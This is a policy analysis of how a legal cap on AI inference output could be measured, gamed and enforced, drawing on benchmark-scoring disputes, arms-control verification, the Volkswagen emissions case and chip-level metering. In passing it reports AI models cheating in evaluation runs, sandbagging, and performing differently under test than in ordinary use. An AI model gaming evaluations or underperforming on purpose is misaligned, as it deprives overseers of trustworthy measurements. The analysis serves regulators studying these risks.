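Two results from 2026 show how much a measurement can depend on the scoring rules and the test software.

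METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave figures ranging from 11.3 hours, if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, to more than 270 hours, if they count as successes. The scoring rule alone made the highest figure more than 20 times the lowest. METR didn't consider these figures robust, and had said a month earlier that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

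The other case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the puzzles to the model, keeps track of its progress and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing long contexts. The foundation published both results on the same day and considers the lower one the fair basis for comparing models.

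The output index would face the same choices as time horizons and puzzle scores, although neither of those measures throughput. The index counts tasks completed at a set quality, so someone has to decide whether a task counts when the system used a workaround instead of doing it as intended. If Astra took the same time with both harnesses, the choice of harness alone would change its rate of correct tasks by 59%.

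The operator's usual harness is probably more relevant to the cap than a neutral one. A neutral harness is better for comparing models, but it would understate the work of an operator with better software. The auditor therefore needs access to the operator's agent software as well as its model. To deal with cheating, the regulator could count only tasks that the system solved by permitted means. Reviewers would then have to examine the runs, because an automatic scorer may count a cheated task as solved.

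### A safety margin and its cost

Even with clear rules, repeated tests will give slightly different results. One way to allow for this is to set the pass mark below the legal limit. Suppose the limit is 100 units of output and the measurement error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of the true value. The regulator wants an operator that is exactly at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

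pass mark = limit × (1 − 1.645 × error) = 100 × (1 − 0.1645) ≈ 84

An operator with a true output of 95 is obeying the law but would fail this test almost nine times in ten. To have a 95% chance of passing, it has to stay further below:

safe output = pass mark ÷ (1 + 1.645 × error) = 83.6 ÷ 1.1645 ≈ 72

It therefore gives up 28 units that the law allows. If its machines could produce exactly 100 units, it would have to leave more than a quarter of them idle.

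| Standard deviation of the error | Pass mark | Highest output with a 95% chance of passing | Allowance the operator can't safely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95 | 91 | 9% |
| 5% | 92 | 85 | 15% |
| 10% | 84 | 72 | 28% |
| 20% | 67 | 50 | 50% |

Better measurement reduces this loss of output. The average of four independent tests has half the error of one, so if a single test has an error of 10%, three more would let the operator safely produce 85 units instead of 72. An operator near the limit might be willing to pay for them.

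The regulator could instead set the pass mark above the limit, at about 116. An operator producing exactly 100 units would then fail only 5% of the time, but one producing 116 would pass half the time. The choice depends on whether the regulator considers it worse to miss a violation or to penalise a compliant operator. A pass mark below the limit is easier to justify when the limit is meant to prevent a catastrophe, although it effectively lowers the limit and so reduces how much inference operators can run.

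A margin can't resolve disagreements about scoring, because the errors they cause don't average out. A margin wide enough to cover the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores would put the pass mark at about 63. One that covered METR's range would put it at about 4, which would prohibit almost everything the law was supposed to allow. The regulator has to settle the scoring rules and the harness before it sets a margin.

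### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Governments have already negotiated a limit stated in equivalent units and measured indirectly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT. The limit applied to weapons that didn't contain that much TNT, just as an output limit could apply to an operator that never runs the reference model.

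Each side estimated the other's yields largely from distant seismic stations, using a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The constants depend on the rock at the test site and the waves' path. With b at 0.75, a typical value, an error of 0.3 in a changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5. That could make a permitted explosion of 150 kilotons look like one of 377. Seismic waves pass more easily through the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan than through the rock beneath Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada overestimates Soviet yields. The dispute over Soviet compliance centered on this difference. During the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, while many seismologists believed the estimates hadn't fully corrected for geology.

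In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. They used seismic stations and instruments close to the explosions, including cables that the expanding shock wave crushed. Both sides could then check their formulas against explosions whose yield had been measured independently. In 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed close-range measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December.

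Governments negotiating an inference limit could use the same approach. Before the limit took effect, teams from each country could test the same installations with the same tasks, compare their results, and then repeat the tests at each other's sites. They would find differences in harnesses, software versions and scoring before these led to accusations. The treaty also offers a precedent for tolerating small errors. The two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations, because neither could predict a yield exactly.

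The comparison fails in two respects. An explosion has a physical yield, which better instruments can estimate more accurately, whereas the output index has a value only under a chosen set of tasks and scoring rules. Two governments could therefore measure perfectly and still disagree about which tasks should count. Other countries can also record the waves from a large underground explosion without permission, but inference sends out no comparable signal, so inspectors need access to the buildings where it runs.

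Calibration also lasts much longer for a test site than for an AI system. The treaty was signed in 1974, the joint experiment took place in 1988, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. The rock under Kazakhstan did not change in that time, so a correction remained valid once scientists had worked it out. An AI operator can replace its model and software within months, and auditors would then have to measure its output again.

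## How could operators game the limit?

Benchmark organisers write their rules, such as MLPerf's ban on benchmark detection, to catch inflated scores. An operator under a cap wants a low reading instead, because the reading determines how many machines it may run:

permitted machines = limit ÷ measured units per machine

An operator that halves the measured figure without changing what its machines do can run twice as many of them. How it would do that depends on the index. A capacity index depends on how fast the operator's hardware runs the reference model, which the operator has no other reason to run. The output index is a ratio, so an operator gains if its own system looks slower or the standard installation looks faster. It also gains if its improvements are in work that nobody tests.

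### Neglecting the reference model

Under a capacity limit, an operator can lower its measured capacity by leaving the reference model untuned. Engineers have to tune serving software to each combination of model and chip, and an operator's engineers do this for the models it sells. In NVIDIA's results for its GB300 rack, software alone raised throughput on DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of 2.8 in seven months. An operator that ran its own models on the newer software and the reference model on the older version could keep 2.8 times as many racks as a well-tuned test would allow. Its declaration would contain no false statement, and an inspector who found the reference model running at about a third of its possible speed could conclude only that nobody had tuned it.

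Operators could also choose hardware that suits their own models and runs the reference model badly, much as chipmakers have designed products to fall just below export thresholds. A company that orders custom chips might give them too little memory for the reference model's caches. Better software would not raise the chips' measured capacity much, because the hardware itself runs the reference model slowly.

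The usual remedy for poor tuning would be for the regulator to commission a reference implementation of the serving software for each type of machine and require operators to run it unchanged, so their own effort would no longer affect the result. The accuracy of the reading would then depend on the skill of the regulator's engineers. If their software reached 60% of the best possible speed on some machine, operators could run two-thirds more of those machines than the law intended. For a custom chip, the company that designed it may be the only one that knows how to program it well. The regulator could offer a reward to anyone who beat the official speed, but outside engineers would need access to a chip that isn't on sale.

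An easier check compares how close the reference model and the operator's own model come to the hardware's limits. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, two accelerators working together could produce at most about 11,500 tokens per second in conversations of 2,000 tokens. Suppose the reference model reaches 25% of that bound in the test, while the operator's model reaches 60% of its own bound on the same machines. The test may then understate capacity by a factor of up to 2.4. Some model designs are harder to run efficiently than others, so the gap justifies a closer look but not a corrected figure. The check also requires information about the operator's model, which a capacity audit otherwise doesn't need.

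### Making the standard installation look faster

If the standard installation completes 20% more standard tasks per hour, every operator's output index falls by a sixth, so operators would have good reason to help the regulator tune the installation. The most harmful help would be software that speeds up only the standard tasks. With a 20% speedup of that kind, an operator with an index of 100 would do as much real work as 120 standard installations.

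Intel's compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a chip, provides a precedent for this kind of narrow optimisation, although the aim there was a high score. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (February 2024) reported that SPEC had added a warning to published results. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* gives the number as more than 2,600. One of them is SPEC's (2023) published result for an xFusion server. SPEC ruled that the compiler had sped up one benchmark with a technique that relied on advance knowledge of that benchmark's code and data and was of little use elsewhere. SPEC left the old results in its database but will publish no new ones that rely on the technique.

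The benchmark was one of ten in its suite. The website Phoronix estimated that the optimisation could raise the overall score by 9%, a figure Tom's Hardware repeats. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ten results, so a 9% rise from this benchmark alone would mean it ran about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10 ≈ 2.4).

TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* credits the discovery to an internal audit at SPEC, though the warnings don't explain how SPEC found the problem. The published results contained a clue. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers with similar Intel chips. The newer and faster chip, tested with a later compiler that lacked the optimisation, scored higher on nine of the ten benchmarks and much lower on the tenth. A regulator could likewise look for one result that is out of line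 with the others. But SPEC added the warnings only after Intel had removed the optimisation, and most of the affected results dated from 2022.

The rules for the newer SPEC CPU 2026 suites ban "benchmark specials", techniques tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that they don't reasonably apply to independent real-world code. A technique counts as one if, for example, the benchmark's name triggers it or the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code. There is evidence that a technique is legitimate if it raises the median speed of an independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on ten runs with the technique and ten without. If the evidence points both ways or neither way, SPEC's committee relies on less objective criteria.

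A regulator could apply the same rule to the standard installation's software. Under a capacity limit, it could reverse the rule and require operators who use a technique to speed up their own models to try it on the reference model too.

SPEC's enforcement would transfer less well. SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest. It encourages peer review and can order a new test if someone appears to have broken the rules. Reviewers from rival companies have a motive to object when a competitor inflates its score. But all operators under an output limit would benefit from an inflated standard installation, so none would have a reason to complain. Before freezing the software, the regulator would have to tune and run the installation itself or hire people with no stake in the limit to do it. An error at that stage would favor every operator for as long as the installation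 remained in use.

### Improving work that nobody tests

An operator can also increase its output without tampering with the test. For example, a hypothetical operator has 90 installations and a limit of 100 units. It uses 30 for types of task in the suite and 60 for types outside it. One standard installation completes 100 tasks of either kind per hour.

| | Start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
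| Tested types, tasks per hour per installation | 100 | 105 |
| Untested types, tasks per hour per installation | 100 | 400 |
| Tasks the operator completes per hour | 9,000 | 27,150 |
| Output index, from a test of all 90 on the suite | 90 | 94.5 |

Real output has tripled, but the index has risen by only 5% and remains below the limit. If the suite had covered both kinds of task in proportion to their use, the index would be 271.5, and the operator could run only 33 of its installations. This could happen without bad faith, since the operator may have improved performance on the tasks its customers wanted most.

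European carmakers have faced a similar incentive for years. EU law limits the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, measured in a laboratory, so a manufacturer benefits from a low reading. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, has documented a gap between official values and fuel use on the road, drawing partly on records that drivers keep on the German website Spritmonitor.de. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* that cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more on the road than in the test, and cars registered in 2016 about 37% more. An earlier ICCT estimate (2016) put the gap at 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. By that estimate, less than half of the official savings since 2001 had occurred on the road.

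ICCT concluded that manufacturers were probably optimising their cars more and more for the official test. According to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Gap between reported and actual fuel economy higher than ever before*, ICCT found that for cars introduced after 2009 the gap grew by an average of 60% with each model change or major facelift. Drivers had no reason to change their habits at exactly those moments, so changes in how people drive probably don't explain the trend. The evidence is indirect, but it is what one would expect if engineers knew the test in advance.

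The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017. ICCT found that for cars registered in 2018, the gap between official and on-road emissions was 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one. It also found that the gap then began to grow again, with official emissions falling by 7.3% between 2018 and 2022 and on-road emissions by only 2.3%. ICCT had warned in 2016 that the new test contained new loopholes.

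A regulator could make it harder to optimise for the suite by changing the tasks for each audit without announcing them. Suppose it keeps a pool of 40 types of task and draws 10 at random each year. If an operator has greatly improved its performance on one type, the chance that at least one audit includes it is 25% after one year, 58% after three and 76% after five. But changing the tasks would also move the index from year to year, even if the operator had changed nothing. The standard installation would have to complete each new set as well. Operators could learn a task once it had run on their machines, so the regulator would have to keep replacing the tasks in the pool. Operators would also find it hard to challenge a reading in court if the tasks behind it were secret. The pool would still leave out any types of work that the regulator hadn't thought of.

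### Measuring ordinary use

EU law now requires measurement outside the laboratory too. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have had to carry meters that record their lifetime fuel consumption and mileage, which garages and inspectors read with the owner's consent. Díaz and colleagues analyse data from about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023. Excluding plug-in hybrids, real-world emissions exceeded official values by 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the test assumes that people drive them on electricity much more than they do. A task suite whose weights don't match real use would produce the same kind of error.

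For AI, an auditor could run a random sample of an operator's completed requests on the standard installation and calculate how many hours the reference model needs for work that the operator finishes in one. This would catch the tripled output in the example above because the sample would include the untested types of task. However, some requests would contain customers' private information, the reference model would fail at others, and the operator would supply the log from which the auditor takes the sample.

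The choice of sample matters even when nobody is cheating. Spritmonitor.de's records showed a gap of only 11% to 12% for roughly the same years as the meters. People who choose to record their fuel use may drive differently from others. Similarly, a log that covered only an operator's paying customers could be unrepresentative.

The regulator can also use data from ordinary use to remove the reward for gaming the test. Díaz and colleagues recommend a correction that would lower a manufacturer's CO2 target in later years in proportion to the growth of its gap. Under an output limit, the regulator could divide the operator's limit by the growth in the ratio between ordinary use and the test. In the example, that ratio rose from 1 to 2.9 (271.5 ÷ 94.5). The operator's limit on the test would drop from 100 units to about 35, which would again allow it 33 installations. The operator would gain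 nothing by keeping its improvements out of the suite if the auditor could see them in use.

Independent checks seem to have helped in the United States. ICCT's Uwe Tietge notes in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) that American authorities have long tested cars already on the road, and that the gap has grown much less there than in Europe.

### Performing differently in the test

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software on certain diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EPA stated in its violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, that the software used steering wheel position, speed,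 engine running time and air pressure to detect a test.

Researchers outside the government noticed the problem first. A West Virginia University team commissioned by ICCT tested three European diesel models, a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5, and the road and laboratory results didn't match. These findings led the EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, to investigate, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained the software, after the two agencies demanded an explanation. By then, cars with the software had been passing the official tests since model year 2009. A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add checks for such software to its own tests of manufacturers' cars, in a statement reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*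 (2015).

An operator under an output limit could likewise give the auditor a slower or less capable configuration than it normally runs. AI systems may also perform differently under test than in ordinary use, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a rigorous science of AI evaluation is still lacking. The auditor could respond by sending tasks through ordinary customer accounts at unpredictable times and comparing the speed and quality of the answers with those in the audit. A large difference would show that the operator had tested a different configuration, or that the service was busier than the test allowed for.

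The university researchers could make their discovery because they were free to drive the cars anywhere. Outsiders can similarly buy access to a public AI service, but they see only how it handles their own requests, not the operator's total workload or the models it runs internally. To check those, an auditor needs access to the operator's systems and would have to measure internal models during normal work rather than during a scheduled test.

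### Dividing one operation among several companies

If the limit applies to each company separately, an operator can get under it by splitting into several companies. Suppose the limit is 100 units and a company's machines total 300. Its owner could divide them among four companies with 75 units each, and all four would comply. If only companies with 10 units or more had to report, the owner could divide the machines among 31 companies with fewer than 10 units each and report nothing. The companies could all run the same models and share the work.

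To stop a developer from splitting its machines among several companies, the law could add together all companies under common control, but it would have to define control. If it used majority ownership, a developer could hold 49% of each company and keep its influence through contracts. The law could instead add up all machines that run the same weights. That would work for a private model, but thousands of unrelated companies may run the same open model, and adding their machines together would put them all over the limit. If the law exempted open models, a developer could avoid the rule by publishing its weights.

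Operators could probably find a way around any single definition. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, describes several rules that failed because they relied on a poorly chosen term. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music, but its definition of a digital recording left out music stored on computer hard drives. A court found that the law did not cover an early MP3 player that copied music only from a computer. The court acknowledged that any recording device could avoid the law if the music first passed through a computer.

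An example from arms control is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so it didn't technically violate the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording in 1979.

### Anti-circumvention clauses and penalties

An anti-circumvention clause would prohibit any arrangement whose main purpose is to lower the reading without reducing the work. It could cover a group of companies with no other reason to be separate, or a configuration that an operator uses only for audits. LawAI recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text and frequently review whether the rule still works. A stated purpose would help a court decide whether the clause covers an arrangement that the drafters hadn't foreseen.

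A clause can also be too broad. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, could be read to make it a crime to break a website's terms of service. Prosecutors charged several people on that basis before courts narrowed the law. Nearly every engineering decision at an AI company affects its output index, including which tasks to improve first, so a broad clause would leave operators unsure which decisions were legal. The law could reduce this uncertainty by listing conduct that is legal, such as running the regulator's implementation unchanged and declaring every company under common control. The legality of anything not listed would still depend on the operator's intentions, which are hard to prove without internal documents or witnesses.

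Penalties have to make up for the violations that nobody discovers. If an operator cares only about money, a fine deters it when:

fine > gain from the violation ÷ probability of detection

Suppose an operator earns an extra $400 million a year from output above the limit, expects to continue for five years, and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. Its gain is $2 billion, so the fine has to exceed $8 billion to deter it. For comparison, the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and a civil settlement of $1.5 billion for about 590,000 cars, or roughly $7,300 per car. Those sums exclude a separate settlement with car owners. Volkswagen also had to accept an independent monitor, and prosecutors indicted six of its executives and employees. Personal liability can deter the people who would have to carry out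 a deception, even if the company could afford the fine.

A fine can't undo harm that the extra output has already caused, which is a serious weakness if the limit is meant to prevent a catastrophe. Penalties also require a violation, and an operator that had merely neglected the reference model, or improved performance on the tasks its customers paid for, would have an innocent explanation. Volkswagen had no such explanation for its software once the agencies knew what it did.

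## Would the limit be as enforceable as a compute cap?

A raw FLOP/s cap would be easier to enforce than either index. Inspectors can apply it by counting chips, whereas a capacity index also requires a test of the machines and an output index requires a test of the operator's models. The choice of unit matters less for hidden facilities, because inspectors have to find a facility before they can measure anything in it.

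### Why regulators chose compute

The case for using compute as a legal measure comes from the debate about training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) list six useful features of training compute. It rises with a model's capabilities and risks, is easy to calculate, and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model. It also rises with cost, so a threshold mostly spares small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives a very similar list.

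The concentration of the chip supply is another advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make high-bandwidth memory. A government that monitors those few suppliers can track nearly every new AI chip.

Most of these advantages also apply to inference. An operator knows the rated speed of its machines when it orders them, and an inspector can check the order. But a regulator can verify a training run's total compute afterwards, whereas an operator can exceed a rate limit for an afternoon and then return below it.

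Heim and Koessler also assess two alternatives that resemble the output index. One is capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. The other is effective compute, the training compute a developer would have needed to match a model's performance without any improvement in algorithms. They rate both as more closely related to risk than training compute, but harder to measure, harder to verify and easier to circumvent. A developer can make a model underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and publishing effective compute figures could reveal a company's algorithmic progress to its rivals. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators not to use effective compute for now.

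*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, partly because it depends on the choice of performance metric. A law that set an output limit would have to choose a metric when it specified the task suite, but the problems of access and sandbagging would remain.

The table applies the main criteria to the three measures. The ratings are illustrative and come from neither paper.

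| Property | Raw FLOP/s cap | Capacity index | Output index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiable | High: chips multiplied by rated speed in a stated format | Medium to high: one agreed test for each type of machine | Medium: the figure depends on tasks, harness and scoring rules |
| Measurable early | High: known when the operator orders the chips | Medium to high: known once a machine of that type is available to test | Low: known only after training and tuning, and changes with each update |
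| Externally verifiable | High: inspectors need not see any model | Medium to high: inspectors need some machines for a few hours | Low to medium: inspectors need access to every model in use |
| Costly to circumvent | Medium: chips with little arithmetic but fast memory count for too little | Medium: operators can leave the reference model untuned | Low to medium: operators can sandbag or improve only untested work |
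| Linked to the chip supply | High: each chip uses up a fixed share of the limit | High, but the share changes with serving software | Medium: the share also changes with every new model |
| Tracks the work done | Low, and falling as models improve | Low to medium: includes better serving but not better models | Medium to high, on tasks in the suite |

### Hooker's objection

The raw cap scores best on every row but the last, which critics of compute thresholds consider decisive. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having about 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker attributes much of the progress to better data and training methods, which can substitute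 for compute.

Under a cap on inference compute, an hour of computation by Aya would count the same as an hour by BLOOM. Hooker's evidence therefore supports counting work instead of compute.

Hooker also objects that existing rules leave out details of how to count FLOP, which creates loopholes, and cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This objection applies more strongly to the indices, because a rule for the reference model has to specify everything a rule for counting FLOP does, plus the tasks, the serving software and the response times. Each extra condition gives operators something else to exploit.

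Heim and Koessler think Hooker's essay lacks nuance, but they agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They defend it as a first filter that identifies which models deserve a closer look. They think regulators should attach light requirements to crude proxies and base costly or final requirements on more precise measures.

That defence fits Aguirre's reporting level of 10^18 FLOP/s better than his hard limit of 10^20, which would ban an activity based on the proxy alone. Aguirre's reason for the hard limit is that inspectors can verify it. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, a regulator could use FLOP/s to decide which operators to audit, and a measure closer to risk to decide how much those operators may run. This would work only if the second measure were reliable enough to justify switching off machines, and Heim and Koessler doubted that effective compute was that reliable.

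### What chips could enforce

A limit is easier to enforce if it is built into the chips. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes several ways to do this, all relying on a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. With metering, the chip performs a licensed amount of computation and then stops until the licence issuer sends a new signed permission. An allow-list restricts which other chips a chip can exchange data with. Aguirre suggests such a list could also limit how fast a model runs.

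Metering limits the total amount of computation, but a regulator can also use it to limit the average rate by issuing licences often. Suppose an operator has 200,000 chips that each run at 10^15 FLOP/s, for a combined rate of twice Aguirre's hard limit. The regulator could give each chip an hourly licence for 1.8×10^18 FLOP, half its maximum for the hour. The operator would then average 10^20 FLOP/s over the hour, but could use the whole allowance in the first half hour by running at double the limit. One-minute licences would reduce that burst to 30 seconds.

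Allow-lists are less useful for enforcing an inference limit. They limit the size of a group of chips that work closely together, which matters for training a large model or running one very fast. But an operator could still serve many users with any number of small, unconnected groups.

Neither mechanism measures whether an answer is good. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more capable system that would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that observes everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" would issue signed receipts for the work done. Other guarantee processors could add up the receipts and confirm, for example, that a result took less than a stated number of FLOP, without disclosing the exact figure or the model.

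Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the device can't detect what people do with a result. If a model finds a flaw in a computer system, the computation looks the same whether the user means to repair the flaw or exploit it. The device could certify a model's score on an automated test, but people would still have to write the test and decide which answers count as correct. Models could also be trained to underperform, a problem Petrie and colleagues describe as very difficult and unsolved.

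A chip could still help to enforce an output limit if someone else measured quality first. For example, the regulator could test each model, assign it a conversion factor and record a digital fingerprint of its weights. The guarantee processor would check the fingerprint and deduct units from the licence at the matching rate. A licence for 1,000 units would last 1,000 machine-hours with the reference model, or 250 with a model whose factor is 4. Any change to the weights would alter the fingerprint, so the operator would need a new factor after every update. Better agent software could raise the model's output without changing its weights, so the chip would keep deducting at the old rate.

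### How mature the mechanisms are

*Keep the Future Human* states that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of its controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is more cautious. It rates twenty mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The five below are the most relevant to an inference limit.

| Mechanism | Use for an inference limit | Ansari's rating |
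|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Confirm the number and type of chips | Currently deployable |
| Location checks that time a chip's replies | Show that declared chips haven't moved | Near-term, in software |
| Metering on the chip | Count operations | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches that need a licence | Stop a chip that has used up its allowance | Requires R&D |
| Limits on connections between chips | Cap the size of one installation | Speculative on the chip; near-term in the surrounding network |

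The disagreement is partly about who might cheat. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations and memory traffic, and a regulator could use them if the operator cooperated. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent.

Stronger designs would probably use only a small share of a chip's transistors, but they don't exist yet. One would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and able to shut down part of the chip when a licence runs out. The blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on a chip the size of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full metering, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take another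 four years. Petrie and colleagues likewise say that high physical security "could take several years".

Until then, regulators would have to rely on inspectors. An output limit would be the hardest kind for them to check, because they would need to know which model each machine is running.

### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the facilities governments know about, tracking new chips, and finding hidden facilities. For each, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the threshold below which the usual methods stop working. They conclude that the search for hidden facilities breaks down first.

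Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100s. At that size a facility typically needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

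The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every facility in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 MW. Four small facilities are too few to establish exactly where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may do better than published research. But the figure applies only if operators aren't trying to hide their facilities. If an operator disguised its cooling equipment, even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice.

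Aguirre's hard limit of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, or 100 MW of power, which is well above the breaking point. The lower limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, which Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to Miotti and colleagues, is right at the breaking point.

### How a constant limit shrinks

An output limit that starts at 10^20 FLOP/s would not stay above the breaking point for long. As models and software improve, each chip does more standard work, so the same limit permits fewer chips:

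permitted FLOP/s after t years = 10^20 ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^t

If efficiency triples each year, the limit reaches 10^19 in 2.1 years, because 3^2.1 is about 10. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, it takes one year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | Years to 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | Years to 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
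| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The range is plausible, though no published estimate measures exactly this quantity. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5 times a year. The fastest estimates of growth in capability density, which concern model size, are more than tenfold a year. A capacity limit would shrink more slowly because it doesn't account for better models.

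The power figures fall faster than the FLOP/s figures if chips also become more energy-efficient. If each year efficiency triples and chips perform 40% more operations per watt, the largest permitted facility would fall from 100 MW to 10 MW in about 1.6 years instead of 2.1.

Hardware controls may arrive too late to help. On the shortest timetable Ansari cites, metering would be widespread in about five and a half years. If efficiency tripled every year, a constant output limit would by then correspond to about 240 H100s.

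A raw compute cap of 10^20 avoids this problem only by permitting more work each year. A regulator that lowered the cap to keep the amount of work constant would run into the same problem at the same time as with an output limit. With a raw cap, though, the regulator could stop at 10^19 and accept the extra work, while the compute allowed under an output limit would keep shrinking unless someone raised the limit.

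### Declared and hidden facilities

For declared facilities, a shrinking limit mainly raises the cost of enforcement. Inspectors monitor each chip wherever it is, so they can enforce a limit of 1,000 chips by the same methods as one of 100,000. If they can't tell what some machines are doing, they can require the operator to turn those machines off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort and expect it to remain reliable because each site can cut power to all its chips from one point.

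An output limit is easier to enforce between audits if the regulator converts it into a number of installations that may be switched on. The regulator can do this once the auditor has established how much work one installation does. Inspectors can then check power use and camera footage without knowing anything about the reference model. The conversion holds until the operator changes its model or software.

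The cost depends on how many sites need monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, enough to run about 100 H100s. Many of these sites do no AI work, but a regulator with a very low limit would have to find out which ones do.

Hidden facilities could use untraced chips from the existing stock. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, ten times the number of H100s at Aguirre's hard limit. If governments tracked all new chips from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and it would become less important as its chips aged. But better models would let the same hidden chips do more work each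 year.

Inference is easy to divide, so an operator could also stay below the breaking point from the start. Twenty secret sites with 5,000 H100s each would together reach Aguirre's hard limit, and each would draw only about 5 MW. Neither a raw cap nor an index would help an inspector find them. Whistleblowers and sales records would help more, although small sites have fewer employees and leave fewer records.

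### Export controls as a precedent

American export controls have used calculated measures of computer performance for decades. The United States has used three in turn.

| Metric | Period | What it counts | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) | 1990s to 2006 | Theoretical operations per second, in millions | Operations on shorter numbers count for less |
| Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) | From 2006 | Peak operations per second on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions | Multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others |
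| Total Processing Performance (TPP) | From 2023, for AI chips | Peak operations per second, in trillions | Multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits |

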